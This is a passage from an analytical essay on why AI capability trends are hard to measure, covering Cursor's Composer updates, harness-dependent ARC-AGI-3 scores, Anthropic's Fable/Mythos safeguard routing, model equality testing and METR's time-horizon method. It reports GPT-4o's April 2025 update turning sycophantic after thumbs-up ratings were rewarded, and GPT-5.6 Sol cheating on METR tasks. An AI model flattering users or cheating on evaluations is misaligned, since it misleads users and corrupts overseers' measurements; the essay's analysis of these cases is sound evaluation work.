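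| Composer 2 | 19 March 2026 | A different base model, Kimi K2.5, with further pretraining and reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.2 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | 18 May 2026 | Kimi K2.5 again, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks | | 63.2 | 69.3 |

The training details for Composer 1.5 come from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), and the latest scores come from Cursor's product page for Composer. Terminal-Bench is a public test of work at the command line. CursorBench is private, and Cursor keeps making it harder, so scores from different editions aren't comparable. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on one edition and 52.2 on the next, where Composer 2.5 scored 63.2. The gain on the same edition was 11 points, but comparing Composer 2.5's score with Composer 2's earlier 61.3 would make it look like 1.9.

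Each name seems to have identified a training run, meaning a base model plus a recipe, but customers couldn't learn everything about either from the name. When Cursor launched Composer 2, it didn't mention that the model started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and users worked it out themselves. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Cursor's co-founder calling the omission "a miss".

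A single version name could cover a long series of checkpoints. Composer 2 was the newest version for 60 days, long enough for 288 five-hour cycles. In August, the product page still listed its Terminal-Bench score as 61.7, the same as in the March report. Cursor was more likely quoting a test of the launch checkpoint than reporting a score that had stayed the same to the decimal through hundreds of possible updates. The page also still advertised an improved checkpoint "multiple times a day".

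Based on the published evidence, I think the bigger gains came from the separate training runs rather than from these updates. Every large gain on a coding test came with a newly named model, and Cursor attributes those gains to a better base, more reinforcement learning and harder tasks. Composer 2 also started from a different network than Composer 1.5, so it can't have inherited the weight changes that users' feedback had produced in Composer 1.5. Composer 2.5 went back to Kimi K2.5 as its base.

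But the 2.28% rise in persistent edits can't be compared directly with the 17-point rise on CursorBench, because they are in different units. CursorBench scores for the first and last checkpoints under one name would allow a direct comparison. Cursor probably has both scores, since it runs the test in every cycle.

Users' behaviour can also improve a model through one large batch of training data, without updates every five hours. Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this when they jointly trained Grok 4.5 on a mixture that included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, some of it recording how developers work with agents.

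Later gains seem to have come the same way, as Grok 4.7 had a new, larger base model and a longer training run. Cursor may have been phasing out Composer by then. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, and by 4 November the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, included Grok but no longer Composer. The menu is weak evidence that the updates stopped. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the tool became Grok Build on 30 November.

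### Why general models are harder to update

Composer had several advantages that a general assistant lacks. It did one kind of work, its users mostly wanted the same things from it, and they reacted within an hour of a suggested edit. A person who asks a chatbot about a tax return may not find out for a year whether the answer was right. Even in coding, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer jobs. When a task takes ten hours, an update cycle of five hours can't capture much about its outcome. They also expect the feedback to become clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

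Each update also puts more of a general model's abilities at risk. New training can damage old abilities because a network keeps old and new knowledge in the same weights, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in January 2026, notes that researchers first saw this in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and that some evidence suggests larger language models are more prone to it.

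IBM sorts the remedies into three families. Developers can mix old training data in with the new, add fresh capacity for each new skill, or restrict how far the important weights may move. The best-known method of the last kind, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to whatever the training is trying to minimise:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

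Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $\theta_i$ is a weight, and $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value before the new training. $F_i$ estimates how much the old abilities depend on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the protection.

A model with a single weight $\theta$ illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the best value is 1 for the old task and 3 for the new task, whose error is $(\theta-3)^2$. Training settles at $(3+c)/(1+c)$, where $c = \lambda F/2$. With no protection ($c = 0$), the weight settles at 3 and the model loses the old skill, while with $c = 9$ it settles at 1.2 and the model barely learns the new one. Real networks do better because they have billions of weights, many of which matter little to any given old ability.

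Cursor could mostly avoid the problem because Composer's new training material was programming, much like the old. Cursor's regression tests would also catch some forgetting, but only in the skills they cover. For example, CursorBench would probably not have shown it if an update had made Composer much worse at French.

Safety testing is another obstacle. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after deployment. Gabe Goodhart of IBM made a similar point about trust, saying that customers expect what worked yesterday to work today and that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users. This risk is more acceptable in a coding tool whose users review every edit than in a model with dangerous knowledge of biology.

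### The argument over continual learning

AI researchers disagreed for much of 2025 about how hard continual learning is. In June, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a huge problem that nobody would solve within a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied in August that there was some evidence it was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Transformer reported all of these statements, but its account does not include Amodei's evidence.

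Lambert, whose doubts about self-improvement came up earlier, takes a third position. He thinks continual learning distracts researchers, and that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from it.

The most discussed research result of that period was Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025. It divides a network into parts that change at different speeds, so that the fast parts can learn new information while the slow ones retain the old. Google's prototype, Hope, beat standard designs on several language tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a flagship commercial model.

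Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought that it probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". In his view, a continual learning system would have to collect its own training data from whatever it encountered, work out what problem it was facing, and learn without overwriting its memories. Composer falls far short of this standard, since engineers decided what to collect, what to reward and when to deploy.

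Douglas's prediction doesn't appear to have come true in the products people use. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a commentary from the second half of 2026, describes continual learning as "entirely explicit", with developers storing notes in text files and feeding them to the model at the right moment. That description is slightly too strong, given what Cursor did, but it fits the big general assistants. According to Hassabis, Google was only looking into the idea.

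### Learning that stays in the context

Optimists argue that developers may not need to update a model's weights at all if it can learn enough from the text in front of it. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) presents their case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. New employees often take six months to become useful. If six months of experience fits into the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, the model can learn the job without retraining.

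Patel doesn't believe this will be enough, partly because long contexts take so much memory. In Llama 3 70B, an older open model, each token of context takes up 320 kilobytes. A million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights, and each user would need a separate store. He concedes that newer designs compress this a good deal. He also objects that whatever a model learns in one session is lost to every other session unless it is added to the weights, which seems to me the stronger objection.

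Getting it there is difficult because training needs so many examples. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, learns a single task, predicting which edits users will accept, from more than 400 million requests a day. One person's working week provides far fewer examples.

Patel's preferred solution is to train the plain model to make the same predictions as a copy that has the whole session in its context. Cursor has already used a small version of this idea. When Composer 2.5 made a mistake in training, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a hint at that point and trained the model to make the same predictions without the hint as it made with it. But this was during an ordinary training run, and the hints addressed general faults, not a particular firm's way of working.

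Patel expects that by the end of 2027 models may learn from a week's work with a user at a time, and that most improvement will come after release. Until then, models will probably keep what they learn in notes and long contexts. This makes progress harder to track, because two copies of a model can have identical weights, and so the same checkpoint number, while one has six months of experience at an accounting firm and the other has none.

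Suppose both copies score 60 on an accounting test in January, and by June the experienced one scores 75. A tester who always starts with a fresh copy will record no progress, while the firm has seen a gain of 15 points in half a year, a rate of 30 points a year. To reproduce the firm's result, a tester would need the experienced copy's stored notes as well as the checkpoint, and the firm may well consider those notes confidential.

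## One model name, several systems: ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-6 Astra

The two copies at the accounting firm are hypothetical, but AI companies already sell systems that share a name and behave differently. OpenAI has changed the weights behind a model name in ChatGPT. It has also built software that raises GPT-6 Astra's score on one test by tens of points without changing the weights. Anthropic sells one set of weights under two names.

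### GPT-4o in the last week of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept retraining it under that name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic. GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

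The GPT-4o update finished rolling out on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used GPT-4o throughout that week could have received answers from the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and then the old weights again.

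OpenAI builds such an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The April changes concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

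An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer on the main signal and on expected thumbs-up ratings. An honest answer gets 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 60% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.80 and the flattering one 0.72. At 50%, they tie. If three changes each take 7 percentage points off the main signal's share, any one of them alone leaves it at 53%, where the honest answer still scores higher, but all three together leave it at 39%, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

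OpenAI checked the update before release, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Its offline tests, which cover maths and coding as well as chat, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because its metrics included the thumbs-up ratings that training had just begun to reward.

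Afterwards OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Announcements would give outsiders a date for each change, but they wouldn't have helped anyone tracking GPT-4o by its test scores, which probably wouldn't have changed unusually that week.

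### Astra's twelve scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Astra's headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are only its best results with each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
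| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores therefore reflect different effort levels as well as different harnesses. At equal effort, changing the harness alone changes the score by between 36 and 81 points.

With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that Astra can reuse earlier work. Across reasoning-effort settings, scores vary by 45 points with the Standard harness but only about 3 with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher using the adapter with effort set to none than using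 the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort setting.

ARC Prize considers both results valid answers to different questions. The Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it. The Standard harness is safer for a trend line because it stays the same from model to model, but it may understate what customers get, since they can use the provider's features.

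Mixing harnesses can badly distort a rate of progress. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. Many people compared this with Astra's 99.9%, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did too. That comparison gives a gain of 92.1 points. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is 54.9 points, which is still very large for eight weeks. The mismatched comparison inflates the rate by about two thirds.

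OpenAI had already found a similar effect with Sol. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) were retained reasoning and compaction. With them on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. So part of Astra's apparent progress in September came from software that could already have helped the older model.

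The harness also determines how much further improvement the test can measure. A model better than Astra could score much higher with the Standard harness, but with the adapter it could beat Astra's best run by at most a tenth of a point.

### One set of weights, two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* introduces them as the same model with different levels of safeguards, and its *System Card* (2026) confirms that their weights are identical. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos is for vetted organisations doing cybersecurity or life sciences work that Fable's safeguards would obstruct.

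Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe uses the model's internal activity to flag traffic that seems related to cybersecurity, and a separate AI model then helps decide whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cyber requests. Biology requests that trigger the safeguards go to Claude Opus 5. A customer who asks Fable 5.1 three questions may therefore get answers from three different models.

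This makes a large difference on some tests. In one, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5.1. Its safeguards fired consistently on all these tests, so it performed almost identically to Opus 4.8, and an outsider who ran them on Fable would mostly be measuring that older model.

The two names give similar results on work that the safeguards rarely interrupt. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is about twice the standard error of the difference, and chance may account for some of it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports closer scores for their successors on a test of scientific research, with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2.

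Scores for Fable also depend on how the tester handles tasks that a safeguard interrupts. In Anthropic's own tests, an Opus model usually took over these tasks, but on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable scored zero on them. If safeguards interrupt 10% of the tasks in a test and Opus would solve half of those, the two methods give scores 5 percentage points apart. Programmers who use Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API have to configure the fallback themselves, so two careful testers could easily report different scores.

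The safeguards can also change after release. Anthropic retuned those on Fable 5, the previous model, so that they fire 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than they did at launch. People who ask such questions now get answers from Fable 5 more often instead of from a weaker model, so Fable 5 has improved for them without needing to be retrained.

A tracker measuring what the weights can do should use the Mythos score and count the two names as one model. Anthropic similarly tests Mythos with the safeguards off when it assesses cyber risk. The Fable score is the right one for tracking how quickly the public gets new capabilities.

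### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

OpenAI, ARC Prize and Anthropic explained these differences themselves. Without such an explanation, outsiders have to detect a change from a system's answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, including medical exam questions and writing code. Programmers could still request either version by its date, so the researchers knew which one they were testing.

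In one task, the models had to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. In another, they had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
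| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

In one study, GPT-4 seemed to become much worse at arithmetic in three months while the older GPT-3.5 improved. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a change in behaviour is not the same as a change in capability, and the study's figures support that distinction.

The prompt asked the models to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June, it skipped the steps, and its answers averaged 4 characters, little more than a "No". It called almost 99% of the numbers composite. Half of them were, so a model that always gave this answer would score 50%, and GPT-4 scored 51.1%.

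Chen and colleagues also ran the test without asking for steps. GPT-4's score fell 8.6 points, from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June, compared with 32.9 points when it was asked for steps. Most of the larger drop therefore coincided with GPT-4's failure to write out its reasoning when asked. To show that it had lost the ability to recognise primes, a tester would have to get the June version to write out the steps and find that it still failed.

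The drop still mattered to customers. A company whose software relied on the March prompt would have got wrong answers in June, even if GPT-4 could have answered correctly with a better prompt. But anyone who calculated a rate of progress from these scores would have concluded that GPT-4's mathematical ability was collapsing.

### A statistical test for a changed model

Chen and colleagues needed questions with known answers, but a model can change a great deal without its accuracy on those questions changing. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole answers instead. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a reference model and to the service being checked. For a closed model, the reference can be a set of answers the tester saved earlier from the same service.

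The tester then measures how alike the answers are. For two answers to the same prompt, similarity is the number of positions at which they contain the same token. If $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity over pairs of answers, the distance between the old and new systems is

$$\text{distance} = \bar{k}_{\text{old, old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old, new}}$$

Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy. It is close to zero if nothing has changed, because an old answer then resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one.

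Suppose the tester asks the model "Tea or coffee? Answer in one word" ten times in January and ten times in June. The model picks tea eight times in January and twice in June. Within each month, 29 of the 45 possible pairs of answers match, or 64.4%. Across the months, 32 of 100 pairs match. The distance is $0.644 + 0.644 - 2 \times 0.32 \approx 0.65$.

To find out how often chance would produce a distance this large, the tester pools all twenty answers and splits them at random into two groups of ten. Only 2.3% of the possible splits give a distance of 0.65 or more. That is below the usual threshold of 5%, so the tester rejects the hypothesis that the January and June systems are the same. With five answers a month in the same proportions, the figure would be 20.6%, and the tester couldn't reject the hypothesis.

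Real tests use longer answers and more prompts. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues typically caught 77.4% of the changes they had made on purpose, such as adding a watermark or quantising the model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save money. The test also caught retraining more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the new training material was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An update to one skill can thus be detected from unrelated answers.

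They then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and each check cost less than a dollar. Meta publishes the weights, so they could run the original models for comparison. Eleven of the 31 services, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that didn't match. One service's answers were about as far from the original Llama's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. The services of Together AI, which Percy Liang co-founded, passed every test. Liang disclosed the connection, and nobody at the company saw the results before publication.

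*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It uses answers from the official service as the reference, so it can check closed models whose weights outsiders can't run. It also uses LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool meant to identify which model is answering. The two methods broadly agreed. At one provider, for example, the supposed GPT-5 differed from the real one on both a maths test and a science test. The test can't show whether the official service has changed since last month unless somebody kept last month's answers.

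### Changed, but in which direction?

In the tea and coffee example, the tester has good evidence that the system changed, but no reason to think it became more or less capable. The test can never distinguish an improvement from a decline, because the distance from old to new is the same as the distance from new to old. Swapping the January and June answers would still give 0.65.

A large distance isn't a reliable sign of a large change in ability either. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between services accounted for about 39% of the variation in the size of their accuracy gap on a coding test ($R^2 = 0.392$). Two systems that both fail nearly every problem can still be far apart, because their incorrect code can differ in many ways.

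Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a test that catches 77% of changes misses the other 23%. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating a pass as certification that the provider is serving the right model. A cryptographic proof that particular weights produced an answer would be conclusive, but the provider would have to cooperate, and in one 2022 system each proof took 41 minutes for a model thousands of times smaller than a commercial chatbot.

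A tester who runs the test every day with a 5% threshold should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changes. Comparing each day's answers with the previous day's can also miss a slow drift, because each step may be too small to detect. It helps to compare them with a fixed set of answers as well, such as those from 1 January. A model updated as often as Composer has nearly always changed since the last check, so the tester would learn more by repeating a scored test on a schedule at the same effort setting.

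An equality test also cannot identify the cause of a difference, because retraining, quantisation, a new system prompt and a watermark can all change the distribution of answers. Fable 5.1's text carries a watermark under a European code of practice that Anthropic signed. Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on quality, but it might still make the model fail an equality test against an unmarked copy.

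In April 2025, outsiders who had saved GPT-4o's old answers could probably have shown within a day that the model had changed. They could also have written a test for flattery and shown that it flattered people. But they could not have found out about the thumbs-up signal if OpenAI hadn't published its account.

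## METR's time horizon, a measure that reached its limit

Repeating a scored test shows whether a system has got better or worse, as long as the test still contains tasks that the system fails. By the spring of 2026, METR was running short of such tasks. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Hours of work are easier to understand than points on an index, which helps explain why METR's chart became famous. But METR can only estimate a horizon well if it has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon.

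### From timed engineers to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The suite that METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides them into 157 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, five research-engineering problems, and 66 small software actions that take a person less than a minute.

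METR starts by timing people, typically about four engineers per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If three engineers succeed in 30 minutes, one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is 76 minutes and the ordinary average is 110. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

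METR then runs the model on each task several times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure. The time the model takes doesn't count. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

$\beta$ is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles, and $\alpha$ moves the whole curve up or down. When $p$ is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

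For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, over which the log-odds of success fall from $\ln 4 = 1.386$ to zero. So $\beta$ is $1.386/3.42 \approx 0.405$ and $\alpha$ is about 3.31 with $t$ in minutes, which together determine the rest of the curve.

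| Human time | Opus 4.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

A model with a five-hour horizon fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks but completes a third of 16-hour ones. People often misread the horizon as how long a model can work unattended.

METR uses a model's release date only to place the finished estimate on the chart, so the method would work just as well for unnamed checkpoints. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that limited capacity may delay a measurement until some time after release, and that METR may skip some releases entirely. Daily updates would be too frequent for METR's staff to measure.

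### Why the doubling time is sturdier than the hours

If one model has a horizon of $H_1$ at time $t_1$ and a later one has $H_2$ at $t_2$, then

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{\log_2(H_2/H_1)}$$

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they thought the trend might have sped up in 2024.

The horizons depend heavily on how long the tasks take humans, and METR treats those times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis without that assumption. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two engineers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

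Most of this follows from the formula. If every human time is twice what it should be, both horizons double, so their ratio and the doubling time stay the same. An error that grows with task length does change the doubling time. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If METR's strongest engineers timed the long tasks, and ordinary ones would have needed 32 hours, the horizon really doubled five times, or once every 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

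Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem. They fit a flexible curve to show how a task's difficulty for an AI changes with the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of that time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

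In the older part of the chart, the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so most of that rise was across the easy stretch. The same doubling time can therefore represent different amounts of improvement in different years, though Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially.

### Five long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. That became a problem the same month, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the interval is wide because METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and because the human times for the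 long ones were more often guesses.

That interval is too wide to be useful for comparing two consecutive models. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 4.8 hours. The central estimates imply a doubling time of 1.9 months, but it would be 18 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours and 20 days if it was 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

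A small example shows how a few tasks can have so much influence. Suppose a model solves 90% of four-hour tasks, and the only longer tasks in the suite are five that take 16 hours each. A logistic curve through those two points gives these horizons:

| 16-hour tasks solved | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 13 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 22 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 171 hours |
| 5 of 5 | No finite estimate |

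One extra success can raise an estimate from about three days' work to about a month's. METR's estimate is steadier than this because it fits its curve to the whole suite. But once the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape at lengths where METR has no tasks to check it.

In May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least 16 hours". Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. A lower bound like this can show that progress has continued, but it can't give a rate, because the true figure might be 17 hours or 170.

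GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure because it cheated on some of the tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs with cheating. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that difference equals a year and a half of progress.

METR responded by leaving models with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend line, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows the same rule in its projections. This keeps bad estimates out of the fit, but the strongest models then can't influence the trend. If they had started improving twice as fast, the fitted line would look the same. The limit also makes some forecasts impossible to settle. In January, Cotra's median guess for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which the old suite couldn't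 distinguish from 48.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objected that Mythos had exhausted the suite only at a 50% success rate, and that METR would find plenty of headroom if it required 80% or 95%. He has a point, since Mythos's 80% horizon was about four hours, well within the range of METR's tasks.

An 80% chart can't simply continue the 50% chart, because the two can move at different speeds. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as older models'. A 95% chart would also need nearly flawless tasks, because if one task in twenty has a broken scoring program, even a perfect model only reaches 95%.

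### Longer tasks and harder judgements

METR extended its measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The new suite includes tasks estimated to take humans much longer than those in the old one, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review.

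Long tasks restore the missing upper half of the curve, but timing people on them is expensive. Four engineers at $150 an hour each would cost $9,600 for a 16-hour task and about $96,000 for a month-long task of 160 hours. Human attempts at ten month-long tasks would cost nearly a million dollars, and some would fail. Experts could estimate the times instead, but the top of the chart would then depend on how well they guess, and ErnestScribbler's untested bias would distort the results most there.

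The reported doubling time is now 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase in the horizon each year. Newsroom America gives four months for the original chart, which is an eightfold increase a year. Kwa and colleagues found seven months for the whole period, so the four-month figure presumably describes recent models. The change from 4 to 3.6 months is about as large as the shifts ErnestScribbler got from reasonable changes of method, so by itself it is poor evidence of a further acceleration.

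The models' results are weaker on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers rated the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. But the same article says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Both statements can be true if the ratings have several grades, because a design can then be borderline acceptable without being one METR would use. In that case, the choice of measure determines whether any progress is visible. The count of useful designs is zero for both last year and this year, while the graded ratings show a clear improvement. It would be a mistake, though, to assume that the next step will take another year because the move from "clearly below" to "borderline" took one.

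Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The way companies train their models probably explains part of the difference between coding and judgement. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

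METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI and a human expert would produce the same improvement. The AI is the better deal only below that budget. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

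METR used interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model to calculate that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% speed-up. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

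A better model can always score higher on this measure by finding a larger speed-up for the same money, so the measure won't saturate as a fixed list of tasks does. But each record makes the next one harder to find, so METR would have to start every model from the same record to compare models over time. METR also stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

### Sixteen minutes of real work

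Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published the same day as METR's update, argues that charts based on time horizons are badly misleading about real work. Naam compares them with figures OpenAI and Google have published on how often their own staff's AI agents succeed. Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. OpenAI's reach the same rate on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam raised the figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that METR-style horizons are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, which would put them at roughly six and nine hours.

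METR had warned about much of this from the start. Its original paper listed "systematic differences" between its tasks and real ones, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes from that list. A program can score every test task, which rules out most work that needs value judgements. The tasks don't involve other agents, few require the model to use a scarce resource sparingly, and very few penalise mistakes. Kwa and colleagues also made their forecast about month-long projects conditional on the results carrying over to real software work. Naam's data concern that condition more than the measurements, and he accepts that the charts may be correct about the benchmark.

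Part of the gap comes from whose working speed is used to measure a task's length. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who already know the code, a task that METR would count as five hours could count as half an hour at OpenAI. That would account for a factor of up to ten, leaving a factor of three or four to be explained by the messiness of real work.

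The larger disagreement is about the rate. Naam says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's post gives success rates for two lengths of task, enough for a rough check using METR's formula. The last two rows of this table come from a logistic curve drawn through each month's two rates, with the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

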